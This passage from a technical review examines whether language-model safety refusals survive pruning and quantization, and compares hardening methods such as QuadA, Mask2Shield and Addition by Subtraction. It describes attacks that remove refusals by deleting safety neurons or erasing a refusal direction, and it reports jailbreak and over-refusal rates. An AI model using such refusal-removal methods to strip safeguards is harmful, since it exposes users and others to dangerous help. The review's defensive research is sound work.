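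That balanced score did not show how many refusals Qwen2.5-1.5B still lacked after general fine-tuning alone. The original model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. Fine-tuning with safety data largely reproduced this pattern, with 59% of harmless prompts refused. After fine-tuning on an alternative mixture without safety data, the model refused only 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. Its balanced score was still slightly higher, at 99% of the original's, compared with 96% for the model fine-tuned with safety data.

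A phrase-matching judge scored the replies. It agreed with human labels on 92% of a sample, after the researchers fixed the same curly-apostrophe fault that Abbas and colleagues found in their judge. With 100 unsafe prompts, differences of a few points could be noise, but the gap in Qwen is far too large to be.

### Deleting weights behind harmful answers

Importance scores can also identify weights to delete to improve safety. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, collect a model's own safe and unsafe replies and compute Wanda scores on each group. They then delete weights with a high ratio of unsafe to safe score, one component at a time, until they have removed about 3% of the model.

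In Mistral-7B, the method cut unsafe replies from 22.8% to 1.2%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 22.7% to 46.0% and the MT-Bench score fell from 8.07 to 7.13. The method took 41 minutes, or under 8 minutes in a simpler version. On an 8-bit copy of the model, it cut unsafe replies from 20.7% to 3.8% and raised refusals of harmless requests from 21% to 41%.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, needed to delete far fewer weights, about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the total. They kept the sign of the SNIP score, which separates weights that support a harmful answer from weights that suppress it. Deleting random weights of similar size didn't have the same effect, so the choice of weights mattered. Their models also became more likely to refuse harmless requests. Neither method makes a model noticeably smaller,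 and both are meant to produce fewer harmful answers than the original model gave, whereas a repair is meant to match the original.

### Which method fits which case

| Method | When it acts | Data needed | Effect on the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrating on refusals | During pruning | Harmful requests with refusals | None |
| AIRD | After pruning | Harmful and harmless requests, original model | About 1% of deleted weights return, unless stored separately |
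| Hierarchical Safety Realignment | After pruning | Harmful examples with refusals, harmless examples with answers, original weights | Up to 180 per million deleted weights return |
| Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning | While the model runs | Activity records for general, harmless and harmful prompts | Keeps the saving in computation, but dynamic pruning saves no memory |
| Fine-tuning on the original's replies | After pruning | Harmful and harmless requests, original model | None if the adapter merges into the remaining layers |

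Someone who still has the original model should first try changing how it is pruned. Using another pruning rule, or using refusals as calibration text, takes minutes and keeps the sparsity, and in the direct comparisons it worked as well as or better than editing the model after pruning. If refusals are still missing, fine-tuning has the best evidence for restoring them after heavy pruning, though merging an adapter into a model with scattered zeros would replace the zeros with nonzero weights. If the aim is only to save memory, 4-bit quantization is a better starting point than pruning. In LLaVA, it saved more memory than 50% sparsity did and lost less than a third as many refusals.

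## Can a model be trained before release so that its refusals survive later compression?

Extra safety training before release can help a model keep refusing after 4-bit quantization. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct about 20 minutes of this training, and the attack success rate (ASR) of its 4-bit copy fell from 21% to 9%. Ordinary safety training produced the entire drop, and the step designed to make refusals robust added little. Three other hardening methods did very well in their developers' tests, but those tests used simulated noise or deliberately removed neurons instead of applying ordinary compression.

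### Why act before release?

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't control how other people run it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs*, write that the developer usually has safety data and the hardware to train on it, while a company building, say, a medical chat service may have neither. The company compresses the model to cut costs and expects the refusals to survive. If the developer trains the model once to keep its refusals under compression, every later copy could benefit, including copies made by people who would never test or repair them.

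The developer doesn't know which compression method people will use after release. Hardening is therefore meant to work for many formats, unlike post-training in low precision, which prepares a model for one, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. One strategy is to make refusals insensitive to small errors in the weights or activations. Another is to spread refusing over more of the network, so that a model can lose some parts and still refuse. Either strategy may reduce general ability or increase over-refusal, even for people who run the model at full precision.

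### Training with noisy activations

Zhang and colleagues studied three kinds of shortcut that change a model's activations and leave its weights at 16 bits. The first replaces complicated functions with polynomials, which makes it practical to run a model on encrypted text. The second sets small activations to zero so that the processor can skip the matching weights. The third is activation quantization. All three weakened the refusals of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on AdvBench:

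| Shortcut | Perplexity | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.05 | 0.2% |
| Polynomials, four methods | 11.3–43.7 | 21–58% |
| 25% of activations set to zero | 8.09 | 28.9% |
| 50% of activations set to zero | 8.57 | 57.1% |
| 8-bit activations, two methods | 9.6–9.9 | 33–42% |
| 4-bit activations, two methods | 10.4–10.8 | 47–55% |

The 8-bit losses are surprisingly large, given that Al Hakim and colleagues found that two other formats with 8-bit activations barely changed the ASR of three models on HEx-PHI. The prompt format may explain part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same generic instruction template instead of its own chat template, which might have made the models' refusals easier to disturb.

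QuadA, the defence by Zhang and colleagues, treats all three shortcuts as sources of random noise. They measured the errors each shortcut caused in the feed-forward blocks. Errors at a block's input roughly followed a bell curve, while errors before its last matrix followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails. They then added artificial noise of both kinds to ten chat models. As the noise grew, each model's ASR rose to a peak, then fell as the replies turned into nonsense. They call the noise level at the peak the "most vulnerable approximation".

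Models reportedly lose safety before they lose general ability. Llama-2-7B-Chat fits this claim, since its attack success rate (ASR) reached 56.7% while its perplexity rose only from 7.84 to 7.91. Llama-3.1-8B fits it less well, because its perplexity had already risen from 8.05 to 14.79 when its ASR peaked at 69.2%.

QuadA adds the most harmful level of noise during DPO training. The noise goes only into the first four to seven layers, depending on the model, because noise in later layers did little to refusals. The loss is

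−log σ( β log[π̃(y_w|x) / π̃_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π̃(y_l|x) / π̃_ref(y_l|x)] ) − λ cos(h_i, h_j)

The first part is the usual DPO loss, but with probabilities computed with noise, as the tildes indicate. It trains the model to prefer the safe answer y_w to the unsafe answer y_l even when its activations are slightly wrong. In the second part, h_i and h_j are the first layer's activations on two different training requests, and the loss falls as they become more similar. Zhang and colleagues added this term because noise had lowered the average cosine similarity between the activations of harmful requests from 0.52 to 0.40 and had mixed these activations with those of harmless requests.

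### A defence tested on its own noise

Zhang and colleagues trained each model on 73,900 preference pairs, then measured its ASR with noise added. They also trained one version without noise and one with noise 10% stronger than the most harmful level:

| Model | Trained without noise | Trained with noise 10% stronger | QuadA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 40.8% | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.8% | 45.8% | 0.2% |
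| Mistral-7B | 71.5% | 52.8% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 35.6% | 22.1% | 0.0% |

The first column is a good control because it shows the effect of the same safety data without noise. For Llama-3.1-8B, the data alone lowered the ASR only from about 69% to 62%, so nearly all of the improvement came from the noise. All ten models ended with an ASR below 2%.

The middle column is hard to reconcile with another result in the paper. If training with noise that is 10% too strong loses most of the protection, the method must be extremely sensitive to the noise level. Real shortcuts differ by much more than 10%. With 4-bit activations, for example, the Laplace errors of one quantization method were about 1.5 times as large as those of the other. But Zhang and colleagues also report that QuadA models kept a low ASR across a wide range of noise levels, including levels above the one used in training. The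 paper doesn't explain this discrepancy.

A bigger gap is that they tested the hardened models only with artificial noise. They measured the effects of real quantizers only on the original Llama-3.1-8B. Artificial noise is random each time, whereas a quantizer gives the same error every time it rounds the same value. Kaya's scrambled copies showed that random errors don't reliably reproduce the effects of real ones, so a model that tolerates random noise could still lose refusals under a particular quantizer.

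The hardened models also resisted jailbreaks. One attack, which hides a harmful request in a word puzzle, worked 75.3% of the time on the original Llama-3.1-8B, 58.4% after DPO without noise, and 0.2% after QuadA. Such a steep drop on an attack absent from training could mean that the model recognises harmful requests better, or that it refuses far more requests of every kind. Zhang and colleagues measured general ability only by perplexity and ran no over-refusal test, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

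### Looking for a flat solution

Liu and colleagues add noise to the weights instead. They first fine-tune a model on safety data in the ordinary way, for 100 steps. They then run 10 steps of zeroth-order optimization, which estimates how to improve the model without computing a gradient. It nudges all the weights in a random direction v, then in the opposite direction, and compares the two losses:

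g = v · [f(θ + εv) − f(θ − εv)] / 2ε

Here θ is the model's weights, f is the loss on the safety data, and ε sets the size of the nudge. Suppose a model has one weight, 0.50, and v is 1. If the loss is 0.90 at 0.51 and 0.94 at 0.49, then g = (0.90 − 0.94) / 0.02 = −2. The loss falls as the weight grows, so the optimizer increases the weight.

Because the estimate uses only nudged weights, it points towards a lower average loss in the neighbourhood of θ, not just at θ itself. For small nudges in normally distributed random directions, that average is approximately

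f(θ) + (ε²/2) · (total curvature of the loss at θ)

Two solutions can have the same loss of 0.10 but curvatures of 2 and 200. With ε = 0.05, their average losses are 0.1025 and 0.35. Zeroth-order optimization therefore favors the flatter solution, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less. Rounding to 4 bits is one such change, so the flatter solution should keep more of its refusals.

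The method is slow because a random direction in a space of 8 billion weights is rarely useful, so Liu and colleagues use ordinary training first. They prove that a single zeroth-order step can make a model more robust on average, but they assume that ordinary training has already brought the gradient to zero, which a hundred steps are unlikely to do.

They also tried a version that changes only four layers. To choose them, they disturbed one layer at a time, once with random noise and once by quantizing it, and measured how much the safety loss rose. For comparison, they chose layers using two pruning scores, SNIP and Wanda.

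### What ten extra steps changed

The table gives the ASR of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on HarmBench, as judged by a classifier. Safety training here means the 100 ordinary steps, and each of the last four rows adds the 10 zeroth-order steps:

| Version | Full precision | W4A16 | W4A4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.7% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
| Safety training | 6.7% | 9.0% | 14.7% |
| + all layers | 6.7% | 6.7% | 14.0% |
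| + four layers most sensitive to noise and rounding | 7.0% | 9.0% | 12.3% |
| + four layers with highest SNIP scores | 7.0% | 11.3% | 16.7% |
| + four layers with highest Wanda scores | 7.0% | 13.7% | 19.3% |

Ordinary safety training accounted for most of the improvement. Quantizing to W4A16 raised the original model's ASR by 10.3 points but raised it by only 2.3 points after the training, a 77% smaller increase. At W4A4, the increase fell from 15 points to 8. This result is useful in itself because any developer can run more safety training.

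The zeroth-order steps did much less. Their best result at W4A16 removed the remaining 2.3 points. The rates are consistent with a test of 300 requests, in which case the difference would be only seven replies. Liu and colleagues checked whether the gain came simply from more training, and report that 100 ordinary steps followed by 10 zeroth-order steps gave a lower average ASR than 110 ordinary steps.

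Other results cast doubt on their explanation. If the model had moved to a flatter solution, it should tolerate random weight noise better, because the extra steps optimize for almost exactly that tolerance. In the version that updated all layers, ASR under moderately strong weight noise was the same to four decimal places before and after those steps on all three safety measures. The model's full-precision perplexity also hardly changed, from 9.4069 to 9.4067.

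The extra steps may instead have changed the weights just enough that some rounded differently. The three four-layer versions had almost identical perplexity and ASR at full precision, yet at W4A16 their ASRs ranged from 9.0% to 13.7%. Kaya's random error patterns produced shifts of a similar size. Repeating the 10 steps with different random directions, and quantizing each result, would show how much of the gain was due to chance.

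Results for a second model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, add little. Its W4A16 copy had a slightly lower ASR than the original, 27.7% against 29.7%, so there was no loss of refusals to prevent. At W4A4, its perplexity rose above 3,000. The classifier gave an ASR of 0%, while a judge that looked for refusal phrases gave 100%.

Ordinary training took only 19 minutes, and the zeroth-order steps another two and a half. Those steps also needed about a third as much graphics memory as ordinary training, because they don't store the values needed to compute gradients. Ordinary training somewhat reduced general ability. The full-precision model's average over eleven tasks fell from 67.8% to 66.5%, and the W4A16 copy's from 65.3% to 62.7%. The zeroth-order steps changed these averages by half a point or less. Liu and colleagues report no over-refusal test.

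### Training with safety neurons switched off

Spreading refusals over more of the network addresses a different weakness. Wei and colleagues showed that an attacker can remove a model's refusals by deleting a small share of its weights, and Dashtbani and Dmitrienko designed Addition by Subtraction to make such removal less effective.

The method first ranks neurons in the feed-forward blocks by how differently they respond to closely matched harmful and harmless requests. It then selects five groups, each about 1% of the neurons, and freezes their weights. DPO training starts with the most important group switched off and switches off another every 200 steps. By the end, the model has to refuse without any of the neurons it originally relied on most. The method then switches all five groups back on, so the finished model has both its original refusal neurons and any others that training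 adapted for refusal.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko trained on 1,000 safety pairs and up to 1,000 ordinary examples. They then let the attacker search the hardened model for safety neurons again. The table's first two results are harmfulness scores from 0 (no harmful help) to 1. The last is the share of harmful requests the model answered after they were reworded, for example with slang or an appeal to authority.

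| Model | Neurons removed, before → after | Refusal direction erased, before → after | Reworded requests answered, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 42% → 13% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 48% → 18% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 53% → 33% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 69% → 27% |

The training also helped against attacks it didn't simulate, which is good evidence that the model didn't just learn to survive one way of choosing which neurons to remove. Tripling the number of removal rounds raised the scores only to between 0.25 and 0.39.

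In an ablation on Gemma-2-2B, the choice of neurons and the gradual schedule both contributed to the gain. The same DPO training with no neurons switched off lowered the removal score from 0.71 to 0.52, and switching off random neurons lowered it to 0.50. Switching off all the safety neurons from the start lowered it to 0.38, and switching them off in stages lowered it to 0.23.

General ability changed unevenly. Llama-3-8B lost 3.7 points on ARC-Challenge and Llama-3.2-3B lost 3.2 on MMLU, while truthfulness scores rose by 9 to 14 points. Refusals of harmless XSTest requests stayed between 1% and 4%, though this test somewhat favours the method because the training data included 150 other XSTest requests. But Deep Refusal, a rival defence also trained on XSTest examples, made Llama-3-8B refuse 48% of the same harmless requests.

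### Masking only the harmful requests

Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mask2Shield*, use a similar idea but leave the model intact for harmless requests. When the model trains on a harmful request, their software sets the outputs of its safety neurons to zero, and the loss rewards a refusal. When it trains on a harmless request, all its neurons stay on and it learns to match the probabilities of the original model. The combined loss is

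5 · (refusal loss with neurons off) + 0.5 · KL(original, trained)

The second term compares the two models' predictions for harmless answers and discourages the trained model from refusing harmless requests. No weights are frozen. Training used 600 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and usually took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

Ying and colleagues hardened ten models and then had a removal attack choose its targets afresh on each one. Out of 313 harmful requests, the attacked models answered 80 to 279 before hardening and 1 to 44 afterwards. The table shows six of the models, along with published results for SafeNeuron, an earlier method that freezes the safety neurons and trains the rest:

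| Model | Answered, original | Answered, SafeNeuron | Answered, Mask2Shield | School mathematics, original → Mask2Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 253 | 137 | 2 | 52.3% → 54.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 270 | 56 | 44 | 79.2% → 79.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 236 | 20 | 7 | 63.9% → 61.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 261 | 54 | 1 | 78.2% → 79.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 210 | 23 | 30 | 33.2% → 26.5% |
| Phi-4 | 273 | 69 | 1 | 90.2% → 88.3% |

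Mask2Shield usually did better than SafeNeuron, but not on Gemma, where it also reduced mathematics performance the most. As with Addition by Subtraction, the choice of neurons was decisive. When attacked, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 220 requests after training with no neurons masked, 209 after the same training with random neurons masked, and 2 with safety neurons masked.

The harmless half of the training also mattered. Without it, the attacked Qwen2.5-1.5B answered no harmful requests, but 73 of its 100 replies to ordinary mathematics problems contained refusal phrases, compared with none when it was included. This is only limited reassurance, because Ying and colleagues didn't test harmless requests that sound dangerous.

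The kind of post-training might also affect how many components a model's refusals depend on. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written safety reasoning, and preference training in three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on reasoning changed how the models computed refusals. But no method produced a model that kept its general ability, didn't rely on a few components for its refusals, and had behaviour that developers could correct with small edits. Making a model easy to correct may conflict with hardening it, since a model whose refusals resist deliberate damage could also resist later corrections.

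### Does resisting removal mean surviving compression?

The published tests of Addition by Subtraction and Mask2Shield don't include ordinary quantization or pruning, and resisting removal attacks doesn't guarantee that refusals will survive either one. A removal attack deletes a few neurons chosen for their role in refusing and leaves everything else unchanged. Quantization slightly changes nearly every weight, regardless of its role in refusing. Routine pruning may delete half the weights, but it removes those that matter least on its calibration text.

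Spreading refusals across more neurons could help or hurt. A simple calculation, not from any of the papers, shows how it could help. Suppose a model refuses when a score exceeds 0.5, and a harmful request scores 1.0. If one neuron supplies the whole score, deleting it lowers the score to 0 and the model no longer refuses. If ten neurons supply 0.1 each, deleting one lowers the score only to 0.9, and the model still refuses.

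Suppose that compression adds an independent random error to each neuron's contribution. If the typical error is 0.2 regardless of the contribution's size, the spread-out version's ten errors combine to about 0.63, and it fails to refuse about 21% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the concentrated version. If each error is instead 20% of the neuron's contribution, the combined error is only 0.06, and the spread-out version almost never fails. Real rounding errors probably fall between these cases.

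Training could also make refusals either more or less likely to survive pruning. A method such as Wanda might keep one neuron that contributes strongly to refusing but delete many weights in ten neurons that each contribute a little. But if training moves refusals into neurons that also handle ordinary text, pruning is more likely to keep those neurons.

Liu and colleagues' layer scores also show that the layers that look most important for refusals are not always the ones where compression hurts refusals most, so results for one threat should not be assumed to apply to the other. In Llama-3-8B, SNIP ranked layers 13 to 16 as most important for safety, while Wanda ranked layers 28 to 31 highest. Noise and rounding did the most damage in layers 12, 24, 29 and 31.

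The closest thing to a routine pruning test comes from Ying and colleagues, who deleted random feed-forward neurons from one hardened model, Llama-3.2-1B. With up to 10% deleted, the model answered at most 2 of 313 harmful requests. But they report no matching test on the original model, which might have done just as well, and they don't say how many replies were coherent after random deletion. Coherence matters because when they deleted the 10% of neurons most associated with safety, one judge found every reply invalid, while another counted 16 as harmful.

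| Method | Tests after hardening | Routine compression? | Format unseen in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuadA | Artificial activation noise, jailbreaks | No | No real format tested |
| Zeroth-order steps, all layers | W4A16, W4A4, weight and activation noise | Quantization only | Yes, both bit-widths |
| Zeroth-order steps, four sensitive layers | The same | Quantization only | Partly, because quantization helped choose the layers |
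| Addition by Subtraction | Neuron removal, erased refusal direction, reworded requests | No | No real format tested |
| Mask2Shield | Neuron removal, random deletion in one model | No | No real format tested |

Most of the models needed for a better test already exist. Zhang and colleagues have versions trained on the same data with and without noise, and both neuron-removal papers describe versions trained with safety neurons, random neurons or no neurons switched off. Quantizing them all with GPTQ, AWQ and a common GGUF format, and pruning them with Wanda, would show whether hardening adds anything to ordinary safety training. The versions trained with random neurons off did poorly against targeted removal, but they could keep their refusals better than the safety-neuron versions under routine compression, which doesn't target refusals.
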